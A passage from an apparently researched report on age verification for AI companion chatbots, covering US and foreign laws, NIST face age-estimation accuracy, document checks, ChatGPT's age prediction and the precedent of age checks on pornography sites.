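Congress has since considered several rival proposals. In June the House passed a children's online safety package, 267 to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called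 the House package "toothless". Another bill, introduced in July by Senators Kim and Husted, would ban chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). On October 9, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no consensus, though one supporter of a minimum age for social media hoped for a compromise after the midterm elections.

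States can also act without a chatbot law. Levy notes that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection statutes. They claim, among other things, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it was not. If courts accept that reasoning, a company could be liable simply for exaggerating how well its age gate works.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

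Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since July 25, 2025. The rule can apply to AI-generated pictures and video, but the Act's definition of pornography for this purpose excludes content that is only text. A companion that sends nude images therefore needs an age check, but one that only writes erotica might not. In November 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of an AI "nudify" site £50,000 for having no such check. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots, but written erotica is generally legal.

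Australia regulates companion chatbots more directly. Industry codes in force since March 9, 2026 require services whose chatbots can produce sexually explicit material, or content promoting self-harm, to check users' ages and keep that content from children. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the eSafety Commissioner ordered the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were protecting children.

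The European Union has no age-check rule specific to companion chatbots. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and since August 2026 companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The clearest enforcement so far came under privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because its age checks were still inadequate two years after the authority's first order.

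### Objections to the laws

Critics of New York's law object that a measure for children will make adults prove their age. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a company must either remove the listed features for everyone or verify that the people who want them are adults. Because the list includes opinions, memory and praise, the checks could spread well beyond erotica. The law does guarantee an alternative to handing over a government ID, and it forbids companies to reuse the data. Companies can also avoid checks by dropping the features, but an assistant that forgets personal matters overnight is worse for adults, so many companies will probably choose to check.

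The wording is a more serious weakness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over a user's safety, but the final text dropped that condition, as Popular AI notes, so even "That's a smart question" might count. California's law forbids only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Applying that standard still takes judgment, but it clearly allows a tutor to praise a correct answer.

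Supporters can answer that New York's attorney general has the power to clarify the law's terms through regulations. Her office also knows what the law was meant to cover, since Senator Gonzalez drafted the bill closely with the attorney general and Common Sense Media, according to the senator's office. Until the attorney general issues those regulations, a company facing $25,000 per violation has good reason to make its teen version colder than lawmakers intended.

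Businesses worry about complying with many different laws. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that the patchwork could burden companies without protecting children. The burden is real, but the rules on age checks are starting to converge. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation techniques to satisfy California and Colorado. Companies have also helped create some of the complexity they complain about. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products.

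Opponents won changes to the two newest state laws. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed letting individuals sue for punitive damages, and the final New York law gives individuals no right to sue. In California, California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March version unless lawmakers amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The enacted version omits punitive damages and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors, both of which were in earlier versions, according to the bill's history at CalMatters.

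The free speech objection may end up in court. Civil liberties groups say the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. States can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. That precedent offers more support for restricting sexual content than for restricting opinions and compliments, which children may lawfully hear from anyone else. Higher courts also haven't resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to hold that it did at that early stage, and the parties settled before a higher court could decide.

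## How accurately can a face or a document show that someone is an adult?

A company that can't rely on a typed birth date will usually ask for a photograph of the user's face, an identity document, or both. The best face software keeps out nearly all 14-year-olds and about 98% of 17-year-olds, but only when it passes just those people whose estimated age is well above 18, so almost every 18-year-old has to take a second check too. The result for people near the age limit therefore depends mostly on the second check. This is often a document check, for which there is much less public evidence on failure rates than for face checks.

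### What happens in a face check

Suppose a 19-year-old wants to unlock the adult version of a roleplay app and chooses to show her face. Going by the account in Rijo (2026), *Explaining facial age estimation*, the check would run like this:

1. The phone's camera takes a photograph or a short video, and software finds the face in it.
2. A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera, and not a printed photograph or a video playing on another screen.
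3. A neural network, trained on faces labeled with their real ages, turns the image into a number. Hers might be 22.4.
4. The service compares that number with its threshold. Where the legal limit is 18, a threshold of 25 has become standard.
5. Because 22.4 is below 25, she has to use a fallback. She might scan a document, enter a credit card, let the service query her mobile operator or use a digital identity wallet.

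Services need the seven-year buffer between 18 and 25 because someone estimated to be 19 could easily be 16. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an open test of age-estimation algorithms, calls a policy with this buffer Challenge-25.

Age estimation needs only one photograph, unlike face recognition, which compares two to check whether they show the same person. An age estimation service doesn't have to learn who is in the photograph or keep it afterwards.

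The liveness test checks only that a living face is at the camera at that moment. Some versions require the user to blink or turn their head, while others look for traces of paper or a screen in the image. The test doesn't show that the face belongs to the person who will use the account, so an older brother can pass it for a minor by looking into the phone for ten seconds. NIST's age tests don't cover liveness, makeup or disguises, so a complete check could let in more minors than NIST's figures for the age estimate alone indicate.

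### Why the average error is misleading

Evaluations usually summarize an age-estimation algorithm's accuracy as its mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimate and the person's real age. This measure gives equal weight to a guess three years too high and one three years too low, although only high guesses let minors in. It also hides rare but large mistakes.

Suppose two algorithms each estimate the ages of ten 17-year-olds. The first is off by three years every time. The second is exactly right about eight of them but estimates that the other two are 32. Both have a mean error of three years, but with a threshold of 25, the first lets in none of them and the second lets in two.

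Real algorithms can also have the same mean error but accept different shares of minors. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's results, which the agency updated in August 2025. The algorithms neurotechnology-001 and roc-001 both had a mean error of 3.2 years on the same photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds. With a threshold of 25, neurotechnology-001 accepted 16.9% of 17-year-olds and roc-001 accepted 6.8%.

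NIST therefore uses three other measures:

- The false positive rate is the share of people under the legal age whose estimate is at or above the threshold. These are the false acceptances.
- Ineffectiveness combines the false positive rates for different ages into one number.
- Inconvenience is the share of adults whose estimate falls below the threshold, so that they have to use the fallback. NIST's published figures count every age from 18 to 71 equally.

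The formula for ineffectiveness is a weighted average:

Ineffectiveness = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ × FPRᵢ) ÷ Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ)

Here *i* is an age below the legal limit, *w* is the share of the population that age, *p* is the likelihood that someone that age would try to get in, and FPR is the false positive rate for that age. NIST assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds and 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try, and calls this model "ad hoc".

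The assumption behind NIST's weights may suit alcohol sales better than chatbots. Many children try chatbots well before their teens, so younger ages probably deserve more weight here than NIST gives them. NIST's ineffectiveness table also seems inconsistent with its other results. Applying NIST's weights to the age-by-age rates for an algorithm called yoti-003 should give a score of about 5% at a threshold of 25, but the table lists 1.6%, so the rates for each age are a safer guide than the combined score.

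### Two algorithms at two thresholds

NIST's clearest results come from photographs taken in American immigration offices, with good lighting, a plain background and no glasses. The table compares algorithms from two established vendors, Idemia of France and Yoti of Britain. The figures for single ages are averages over twelve groups, one for each sex from each of six regions of birth.

| | idemia-002, threshold 25 | idemia-002, threshold 28 | yoti-003, threshold 25 | yoti-003, threshold 28 |
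|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-year-olds accepted | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 16-year-olds accepted | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17-year-olds accepted | 1.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18-year-olds sent to a second check | 97.0% | 99.1% | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 89.8% | 96.7% | 75.8% | 92.7% |
| All adults aged 18–71 sent to a second check | 14.0% | 19.4% | 9.2% | 15.2% |

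If 1,000 17-year-olds tried to pass an age check with a threshold of 25, idemia-002 would let in 19 and yoti-003 would let in 67. Raising the threshold to 28 would cut those numbers to 7 and 19. Younger teenagers rarely get through in either case.

In the last row, only a modest share of adults would need a second check, because most people between 18 and 71 are well over 30. A service whose users are mostly in their early twenties would have to send most of them to a second check.

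Better software wouldn't send many fewer adults to the fallback. Even an algorithm that estimated every age perfectly would send everyone aged 18 to 24 there, and those are seven of the 54 ages that NIST counts, or 13%. The idemia-002 figure of 14% is close to that. The yoti-003 figure is lower partly because the software mistakes some young adults for people of 25 or older, and the same tendency lets in more 17-year-olds.

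The table also shows that requiring a threshold of 25 wouldn't guarantee a particular level of protection, because that depends on which software a company buys. At a threshold of 28, yoti-003 accepts the same share of 17-year-olds as idemia-002 does at 25, and sends similar numbers of adults to the fallback. The weakest algorithm in NIST's results, hzailu-001, accepted 52% of 17-year-olds and 25% of 14-year-olds at a threshold of 25. A regulator could instead cap the share of 17-year-olds who get in and let each company set whatever threshold its software needs.

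A wide buffer also weakens New York's requirement that companies offer an alternative to handing over a government ID. A face check seems to meet that requirement, but with idemia-002 and a threshold of 25, only about 6% of 19-year-olds would pass. Most 19-year-olds would therefore still need a document, unless the company also accepted something like a credit card.

### How fast the software is improving

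The best algorithms have improved since NIST began its current series of tests, though the gains are getting smaller. In the first round, published in May 2024, the lowest false positive rate with a threshold of 25 was 4.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported that an Idemia algorithm had lowered it to 2.4% by that October. The lowest rate was 1.9% in August 2025.

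In NIST's update of May 15, 2026, the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That figure probably refers to 17-year-olds, since the earlier figures match NIST's rates for that age. Its margin of error is one percentage point either way, so the small improvement since August 2025 may be due to chance.

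NIST updated its results again on July 29, 2026. No single algorithm is best at everything. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the threshold, the weight given to different ages, the mix of people and the resolution of the images. A company that picks the overall leader may still get poor results for its own users.

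### Office portraits and bedroom selfies

Few selfies will be as good as an immigration office portrait. NIST also tests algorithms on photographs from border crossings, where an officer uses a cheap webcam and the traveler may be looking slightly away. In the first round of tests, the lowest false positive rate on these photographs was 13.0%, nearly three times the lowest rate on office portraits.

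Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, prefers to judge the software on a different set of NIST's pictures, the larger police mugshots, which he considers the closest match to a phone selfie. On those, Yoti's newer algorithm had a mean error of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30. Tombs presents this result as an answer to critics who dismissed Yoti's own tests as untrustworthy.

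The result supports Yoti's claim that its software works well on good images. But it covers one sex and one racial group, and it is a mean error, which doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds would pass as adults.

Estimates can also change when the person hasn't. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way, and NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of his pictures. The estimate changed by roughly one to three years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. The algorithms in the first round also overestimated his age by about five years, and NIST could not explain why. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

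NIST's rates come from one attempt per photograph, so they understate a minor's chance of passing if a service allows retries. If each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old with a 6.7% chance of passing would have a 29% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The real increase is smaller because someone who looks 15 will look 15 each time. A service can avoid much of the problem by limiting attempts.

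### Australia's trial without a buffer

Figures published in 2025 from the Australian government's trial of age-check technology seem to contradict NIST's. Australia was preparing to bar under-16s from social media, so the trial tested a minimum age of 16. With no buffer, face estimation accepted 73% of 15-year-olds and 38% of 13-year-olds.

The results differ mainly because the software's task in the Australian trial was much harder. A 17-year-old has to look at least eight years older than he is to pass NIST's test, while a 15-year-old in the trial had to look only about a year older. The trial also used different photographs. Its averages don't describe any product a company could buy, because they pool the results of several vendors and exclude two others.

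The missing buffer is only part of the explanation. The software estimated that 73% of the 15-year-olds were 16 or over. If its estimates had been too low as often as too high, that share would have been under half, so it must usually have overestimated their ages. It is unclear how many people over 16 the software wrongly refused, because the trial report gives different figures in its text and in a table.

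A buffer is also less practical at 16 than at 18. With a threshold of 23, nearly every 16-year-old would need a document check, and many of them have neither a passport nor a driver's license. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, considers current methods reasonably good at separating adults from under-18s but found far fewer that can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

For permissive roleplay, face estimation can therefore be useful at an adults-only gate, where most people it turns away have another way to prove their age. It is much less suited to deciding which teenagers are old enough for a teen version.

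### Whose age the software gets wrong

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. With a threshold of 25, yoti-003 passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia as adults, compared with 2% of the boys. It passed 11% of girls and about 1% of boys born in East Africa, and 5% of girls and fewer than 1% of boys born in Eastern Europe. Most algorithms let in more girls than boys, but some do the opposite.

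Region of birth can matter even more. An algorithm that the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology submitted in 2023 accepted 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. The company's next version cut the West African figure to 10% but left the rate for boys born in East Asia almost unchanged, at 37%.

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Its *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card on one algorithm, lists the countries, none of which are in the Americas or Western Europe. So the results can't directly show how often the software would misjudge a teenager born in Ohio. Some groups are also small, which makes their rates less certain. For 17-year-old boys born in West Africa, idemia-002 had a rate of 3%, give or take 2 points.

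Software that tends to overestimate the ages of women and girls lets in more girls, but it also means fewer women have to show a document. An algorithm that the identity company Entrust submitted in 2026 wrongly failed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, according to Biometric Update. Those rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

The gaps in accuracy between groups are narrowing. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 a new algorithm from the American firm ROC had a mean error of 2.9 years for women born in West Africa and 2.5 years for men. But a company could still meet an overall target while its software admitted one in eight teenage girls from a particular background, and only separate rates for each group would reveal this.

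### How a document check works

A document check relies on a recorded birth date instead of an estimate of the user's age. The user photographs a passport, driver's license or identity card, and software identifies the type of document, reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. A stricter version also asks for a live selfie and compares it with the photograph on the document.

Some documents are much harder to fake than others. The machine-readable lines at the bottom of a passport include the birth date and a check digit calculated from it. If someone changes the date without updating the digit, the two no longer match. Most modern passports also contain a chip that many phones can read. The issuing country digitally signs the data on the chip, so changing the birth date would make the signature invalid.

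A photograph of a driver's license has no such protection, so the software has to judge whether the lettering, spacing and background pattern look right, and whether the camera is pointing at a real card or at a picture of one on a screen.

The great advantage of a document is precision. If it is genuine and the software reads it correctly, the check can distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. It needs no buffer, so it can settle the cases between 18 and 24 that a face check leaves open.

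### How often document checks fail

NIST's age evaluation doesn't cover document checks, so there are no comparable rates for them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial document-validation systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update called the results "sobering", and its headline described most document validation as "disastrously ineffective".

That is a trade publication's judgment, not an error rate, so it can't be used to estimate how many minors would get past a particular service's checks. But it is evidence against the common assumption that ID checks are much more reliable than face checks. A legislator who accepts "government ID" without asking how well the software detects fakes may be approving a check that is less reliable than a good face estimate.

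### Whose birth date is it?

Even a perfect document check establishes only the age of the person named on the document. It proves the user's age only if that same person completes the check and uses the account afterwards.

A 16-year-old can pass a document check with her 22-year-old sister's license if the service asks for nothing else. The card is genuine and the software reads the birth date correctly, so no improvement in forgery detection would stop her.

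A face match is meant to catch this. The software compares the selfie with the photograph on the license and scores how alike they are, and the company decides how high the score must be. License photographs may be years old, so a strict setting will refuse adults who have grown a beard or lost weight, but a more lenient one will let more girls pass with a sister's license. The liveness test is important here too, because without it the girl could hold up a photograph of her sister.

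Even an accurate face or document check doesn't help if an adult, such as a child's older sister, completes it and hands the phone back. Borrowing an adult's face or document is among the simplest ways to get around an age check.

A fallback document check can let through more 17-year-olds than the face check does. For a rough estimate, suppose a service uses idemia-002 with a threshold of 25, and every 17-year-old who fails the face check tries the document check. If one in ten of them gets through with someone else's ID, about 11.7% of the 17-year-olds end up in the adult version, 1.9% through the face check and 9.8% through the document check.

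Raising the threshold to 28 would reduce the total only to 10.6%, and it would send more adults to the document check. Halving the number who succeed with a borrowed ID would reduce the total to 6.8%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but unless the true number is very small, a company with good face software will keep out more minors by improving its document check than by raising its threshold.

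## How accurately can a chatbot infer age from how an account is used?

Instead of photographing all its users, a chatbot company can guess their ages from data it already holds, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. In the latest known figures on its errors, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. In the closest independent test, software that read only conversations missed about 10% of minors. That test left out roleplay, where age is harder to guess because people write as characters.

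### The signals

In January 2026 OpenAI listed four kinds of signal: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page adds the general topics a user talks about. Neither page gives the weight of each signal.

None of these clues is strong on its own. Someone who was 13 when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 is still 17, so even the oldest account could belong to a minor. An account that is inactive during school hours could belong to a pupil or a teacher, and the pattern disappears in the summer. Questions about algebra homework could come from a parent. The software has to combine many weak clues, and a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same final year of school may produce the same ones.

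Biometric Update compares the system to YouTube's. Less is known about Character.AI's in-house tool, since press accounts give little detail about the signals it uses and no error rate.

### What happens when the system is unsure or wrong

OpenAI defaults to the safer teen version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, so some adults will be given that version by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults this happened to, some of whom felt that correcting the error invaded their privacy. These complaints don't show how common the mistake is.

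An adult with an eligible account can appeal by passing Persona's selfie or ID check. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

To appeal, these adults must take the face or document check that age prediction was supposed to spare them. This will probably be hardest on the youngest, since a 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to have habits like a minor's. If Persona applies a buffer to its selfie check, the 19-year-old will probably need an ID as well.

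### Two error figures from March 2026

The Wall Street Journal's 12% is a false acceptance rate, and Futurism reports that it came from inside sources. Engadget dates it only to "at one point" and The Decoder to "at times", so the measurement could be older than the January rollout. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

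The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% in internal testing, which it takes to mean that one in ten users is misclassified. It doesn't date the test or give separate error rates for minors and adults.

The two figures could come from the same test. Suppose a tenth of users are minors. If the software is wrong about 12% of them and slightly under 10% of the adults, it is wrong about 10% of users overall. But software that classified every user as an adult would also be wrong about 10% of them, so an overall error rate is almost useless for judging how well a system protects minors.

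No newer rate appears to be public. Neither OpenAI's January announcement nor its help page, updated in November 2026, includes one.

### Twelve million accounts

About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder. If the 12 percent error rate applied to all of them, 12 million accounts would be in the wrong version. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a 15-year-old who gives her real age starts in the teen version by default.

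Not all of the 12 million minors would have seen erotica if OpenAI hadn't shelved adult mode. Users would have had to choose the mode, and they might have faced a second check, since The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's app code referred to planned age verification for it. To use invented fractions, if one in ten of the 12 million had tried to unlock the mode and the second check had stopped three-quarters of those, 300,000 would have got in. More than one in ten might well have tried, because minors who want erotica have the most reason to give a false age.

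### Moving the threshold

Age-prediction software typically gives each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the teen rules apply. As with face checks, lowering that threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

The table shows this trade-off for a million accounts, with scores from 0 to 100. It assumes that 10% of the accounts belong to minors. That figure and the error rates are invented, except for the 12% in the middle row, which is the Journal's figure.

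| Teen rules apply from a score of | Minors treated as adults | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25,000 (25%) | 18,000 (2%) | 19% |
| 50 | 12,000 (12%) | 72,000 (8%) | 45% |
| 30 | 4,000 (4%) | 225,000 (25%) | 70% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches 13,000 more minors and restricts 54,000 more adults, about four for each minor. Lowering it again to 30 catches another 8,000 minors and restricts another 153,000 adults, or 19 for each minor. The ratio rises because the minors not yet caught are those whose habits look most like an adult's.

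The share of users who are minors matters as much as the threshold. If half of the million accounts belonged to minors, the same software at a threshold of 50 would let 60,000 minors through and wrongly restrict only 40,000 adults. A roleplay app popular with teenagers could therefore admit far more minors than a general assistant with the same number of accounts and the same software.

### An outside test of ChatGPT

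The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to get OpenAI's system to detect a child. In August and September, testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They asked about locker combinations, puberty and summer camps, and sometimes said they were 13.

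ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, and some correctly repeated that the user was 13. But the accounts stayed in the adult version, and the testers never received a request to verify their age.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when information is incomplete, because an account with a week of activity has little history. The system may give a stated age a lot of weight, or wait for a longer record before overriding it. The test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and adults following a test plan may not use ChatGPT as children do. The institute also receives some of its funding from makers of the technologies it evaluates. Still, the test showed that the language model could use the fact that someone was 13 in its answers while the account's age category stayed the same.

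### Guessing age from words and voices

Outside researchers generally can't see a company's account records, so they test what software can infer about age from conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a collection of 8,328 synthetic Chinese conversations. Some were based on real requests for emotional support, and others on school textbooks and adult courses. The final test used 833 conversations with minors and 832 with adults, none of which directly stated the speaker's age or stage of life.

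The system combined a small language model from Google with rules that made it quote its evidence and check that the evidence was about the speaker. It identified 90.4% of the minors and missed about 80. It also wrongly flagged about 52 adults, or 6%, judging by the published precision. The same model with a plain prompt found nearly as many minors but flagged about 18% of the adults.

Those results would be worse on a service with few minors. If minors made up 10% of users, nearly four in ten people the better system flagged would be adults. A newer, larger model might do better, since the study's model was already dated.

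The study has only two age groups, under 18 and 18 or over, so it can't show how well the system separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Human performance suggests that some conversations don't contain enough information to judge age. Fifty adults read 40 of the conversations, many of them difficult, and judged 73% correctly on average. On the five that the researchers classed as boundary cases, they got 55% right, little better than chance. The software scored between 60% and 78% on the same 40, depending on the run.

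When the system had too little evidence, it labeled the speaker an adult, the opposite of OpenAI's stated default. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, describe European Commission guidelines for judging a method based partly on whether it works consistently in real conditions and resists attempts to get around it. The study's accuracy results can't establish either one because they came from synthetic conversations rather than real chat logs.

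A teenager's formal writing can also mislead a model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hesitant answer. The best model attributed it to an adult in 8% of trials, and the worst did so in 90%. When the models had to estimate the writer's age without a list of options, the most accurate one came within three years only a third of the time.

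Lee chose these texts because they defy stereotypes, so the error rates aren't typical. But the three weakest models reported average confidence of 73% to 88% while doing no better than chance. A company that required proof of age only when such a model reported low confidence would miss many of the model's mistakes.

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing, and their voices don't reliably reveal their age either. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three language models that accept audio. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model that answered also classed some children aged 5 to 11 as adults.

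During the study, one provider replaced its model with a successor that refused nearly all questions about age. A roleplay company that rents its model from another firm could lose its age check through a similar update it didn't choose.

### Australia's review of age inference

The Australian government's trial was more favorable to age inference. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) calls it "viable and effective in a variety of use cases". But the reviewers assessed this method only from nine providers' documents, interviews and public statements. They did no hands-on testing and didn't check any provider's accuracy. This is evidence that companies can build and run such systems, but not that the systems make few mistakes.

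The review is more useful for explaining which evidence to trust. It divides inference into three steps: finding a fact about someone, confirming that it belongs to this user, and drawing a reasonable conclusion about age. For example, a service might find a name on the electoral roll, match it to the user's name and address, and conclude that the user is probably over 18, because Australians can't vote before that age.

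A chatbot usually has only weak evidence of a user's age. The Age Check Certification Scheme treats browsing habits and app preferences with caution, and rates an inference from preteen slang as low confidence. Age inference can also fail in other ways, for example when a family shares an account.

Some providers ignored an inferred age between about 17½ and 18½ and sent the user to a face check instead. This is sensible, but it means inference can't settle the cases closest to the legal limit.

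### Characters and missing history

Roleplay weakens the evidence further. Suppose a 34-year-old man plays a 15-year-old runaway in a fantasy story. He writes in the first person about a strict father, a curfew and a test he hasn't studied for. A real 15-year-old plays a divorced detective who complains about his mortgage. If the software takes their words literally, it will restrict the man and give the teenager the adult version.

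Zhang and colleagues designed their system to disregard clues about other people, such as a user's children, and memories of the user's own school days. Fiction is harder because "I" can refer to either the user or the character. The conversations in their study involved people seeking support or knowledge, so the results don't show whether the system could tell a user from a character.

A company could require proof of age whenever a user claims to be a minor. That rule would have caught the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts, but it would also interrupt a 34-year-old whenever his character mentioned being 15. Clues from outside the roleplay may work better, such as the hours when the account is active, a credit card in the user's name, or a remark that the user's mom is calling them to dinner.

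Most of those clues take time to collect. A new account may have only a stated age and one conversation, and a visitor who hasn't logged in has no account history. The safe choice for a permissive roleplay product is to keep both kinds of user in the restricted version, so an adult who wants the mature version on the first day has to pass a face or document check anyway.

Inferring age from account use could still be valuable after a user passes an age check, because it might reveal that a child is using an account that an older sister verified. OpenAI gives up this safeguard when it stops predicting the age of verified users. That spares adults further profiling, but it also means that a child who passes the check once with someone else's face or ID is no longer subject to age prediction.

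## What happened when pornography sites had to check age?

Pornography sites are the closest precedent for an adults-only chatbot. They supply sexual content with a legal age limit of 18, and many are small or foreign. Since 2023, Britain and half of the American states have required these sites to do more than ask for a birth date. Sites that complied lost much of their traffic, but in the best American data, adults' total viewing fell by only about a tenth. No one yet knows how much less pornography children see as a result.

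### What the laws accept as proof

Louisiana's age-check law, the first in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Many of these laws apply only to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual.

Texas accepts government ID or a method that relies on "transactional data", such as mortgage or employment records. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in.

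The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, challenged the Texas law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The majority reasoned that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. It therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and didn't require Texas to show that it had chosen the least restrictive method. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Texas should have had to show this, because the law impedes adults' access to speech that the Constitution protects for them, as SCOTUSblog reports.

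The industry also told the court that children would find the same material on other sites. The majority replied that a law doesn't have to cover every source to be valid. The decision therefore allows states to require age checks, whether or not the checks reduce what children see.

Britain accepts more kinds of proof. Its duties began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own pornography and on July 25, 2025 for sites where users upload it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can be good enough:

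- facial age estimation;
- a photo ID matched to the user's face;
- a credit card check;
- confirmation from the user's bank;
- a check with the mobile operator;
- an age estimate from the user's email address;
- a digital identity service.

On the pornography services whose records Ofcom examined, 68% of completed checks used facial age estimation and only 2% used digital identity services.

France passed its own law in 2024. It requires sites to offer at least one age check that hides the visitor's identity from the site and the site's identity from the firm doing the check. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, withdrew from France in June 2025 in protest.

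### Comply, withdraw or carry on

Pornhub also withdrew from most of the American states with these laws. It stayed in Louisiana, where a state-backed digital ID let visitors prove they were adults without revealing much else, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't apply to it. XVideos and XNXX, its two largest competitors, have a Czech owner and kept operating without checks.

Many smaller sites seem to have done the same. Researchers for Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* visited the million most popular websites from Texas, Georgia and New York in August 2025 and looked for software from 30 age-check firms. Among sites that label themselves as adult, they found it on 14.8% in Texas and 13.7% in Georgia. These are minimum figures, because the software may appear only after a visitor logs in, and a site that blocks the whole state doesn't need it.

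Compliance is much better in Britain, at least among popular sites. By June 2026, eleven months after the deadline, all ten of the most popular pornography services and 64 of the top 100 had age checks. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British visitors, and the other 26 did neither. Among the less visited services in Ofcom's analysis, a quarter or fewer had checks.

XVideos and XNXX, which had ignored American state laws for years, check ages in Britain, so a foreign owner doesn't put a site beyond the reach of regulators. They may have complied in Britain because it has a single national regulator, whereas each American state has to bring its own case.

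### Less traffic to the sites that check

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google searches to measure how people responded to the state laws. For each state with a new law, the researchers used a technique called synthetic control, which estimates how searches would have developed without the law from trends in states that didn't have one. The estimate had to match the state's real searches before the law took effect, so any later gap could reasonably be attributed to the law. The researchers published their predictions and method before running the main analysis, then repeated it with thousands of variations to check that the results didn't depend on any one choice.

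| Searches for | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or withdrew | −51% |
| XVideos, which did neither | +48.1% |
| VPNs, which can hide a user's location | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

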